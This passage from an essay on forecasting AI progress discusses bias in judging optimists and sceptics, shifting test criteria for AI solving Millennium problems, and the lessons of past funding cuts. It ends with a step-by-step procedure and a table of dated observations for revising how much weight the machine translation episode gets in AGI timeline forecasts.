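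Many people discount optimists' forecasts because of their interests, but don't discount sceptics' forecasts at all. In January 2025 Hassabis said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium problem, and might do so in a year or a year and a half. Some LEAP panellists dismissed this as corporate talk. One preferred the judgement of the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about such problems. Hassabis meant the Navier–Stokes problem, which a rival company went on to solve. His forecast was still much closer to the truth than the president's, although he had an interest in the outcome and the president did not. Sceptics can also be wrong for decades without anyone noticing, because "not soon" has no deadline. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter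 long expected a humanlike machine mind to take hundreds of years, and publicly changed his view only after language models had caught him "completely off guard".

The Millennium problems also show how people can change the criterion after making a forecast. LEAP asked about AI that solves a problem or substantially helps. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires an AI that works independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal, and its median forecast was December 2035. Alpöge's guidance probably rules out the Riemann proof under the second test but not the first. Both tests are fair because both were published in advance. The mistake is to forecast under the looser test and then, when AI passes it, claim that only the stricter one mattered. Some LEAP panellists also gave low probabilities because the prize rules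 require a two-year wait after publication, so they were forecasting when someone would receive the money, while others were forecasting when the problem would be solved.

A funding cut doesn't prove that an approach can't work, though people treat it as proof. The American government kept funding some translation projects after ALPAC, contrary to a leading AI textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Even if it had cancelled them all, that would show only that officials in 1966 no longer expected a return soon. The textbook also describes how money for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing after Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 on what simple networks couldn't do, yet the best translation systems of 2026 are neural networks. The funders' decision was still reasonable evidence about the next few years. Muehlhauser quotes Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who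 in 1963 called neural networks important but expected nothing spectacular from them for a decade or two.

### A procedure, with dates for revising the answer

A forecaster who wants to use the episode for a particular timeline claim could proceed like this:

1. Write down the claim with a date and a test. Give a separate probability that someone stops the work first.
2. Choose a rule for selecting past cases before looking at how they turned out. Search for successes as hard as for failures, and enter machine translation once.
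3. Make one estimate from those cases and another from current trends, without letting either influence the other.
4. Decide how likely it is that the remaining work needs a method nobody has, as machine translation did in 1960. Use that probability as the weight on history. A forecaster who has no idea could start at 0.5, which gives 27.5% with the numbers above.
5. Apply the same discount for interest and track record to people on both sides. If their opinions already shaped either estimate, don't adjust for them again.
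6. Write down which future observations will change the weight, and by how much.

The last step matters most, because a forecaster who decides afterwards what an event meant can make it fit any view. The table lists some suggested observations for a claim about AGI.

| When | What to check | More weight on machine translation if | Less weight if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | The AI Futures Project's 2026 survey on test scores, revenue and how much AI speeds up work | Scores rose as forecast but revenue and speed fell short | Revenue and speed kept up with the scores |
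| End of 2027 | Erdil's predictions about video games and laundry robots | Both fail | Both come true |
| End of 2027 | METR's ratings of the AI tests that models design | Still "borderline" | Clearly good enough to use |
| End of 2027 | A long search for ordinary tasks the best model can't do, as Legg proposes | Searchers soon find many | Searchers find none in months |
| October 2029 | The far end of Hassabis's range | No AGI, and nobody can name what is missing | AGI, or a short list of known problems |
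| End of 2030 | The share of LEAP's experts who call weak self-monitoring and learning a serious limitation of AI | Well above the 55% they predicted | Well below it |

Laundry and video games are worth watching because robotics and games have lagged behind forecasts since 2016. Success there would show that general methods work where progress has been slowest. The 2030 question tests whether the hardest part is still to come, although it measures expert opinion rather than AI itself.

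In spring 2026, LEAP's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. This is a reason to give the machine translation episode slightly less weight, but only slightly, because METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs.

It would be reasonable to move the weight by 0.05 or 0.1 for each observation, counting several as one if they point the same way for the same reason. If a chief executive brings a forecast forward by a year without new reasons, the weight shouldn't change, because there is no new evidence. A fall in AI companies' share prices or a government ban shouldn't change it either, because those belong in the separate probability from the first step.
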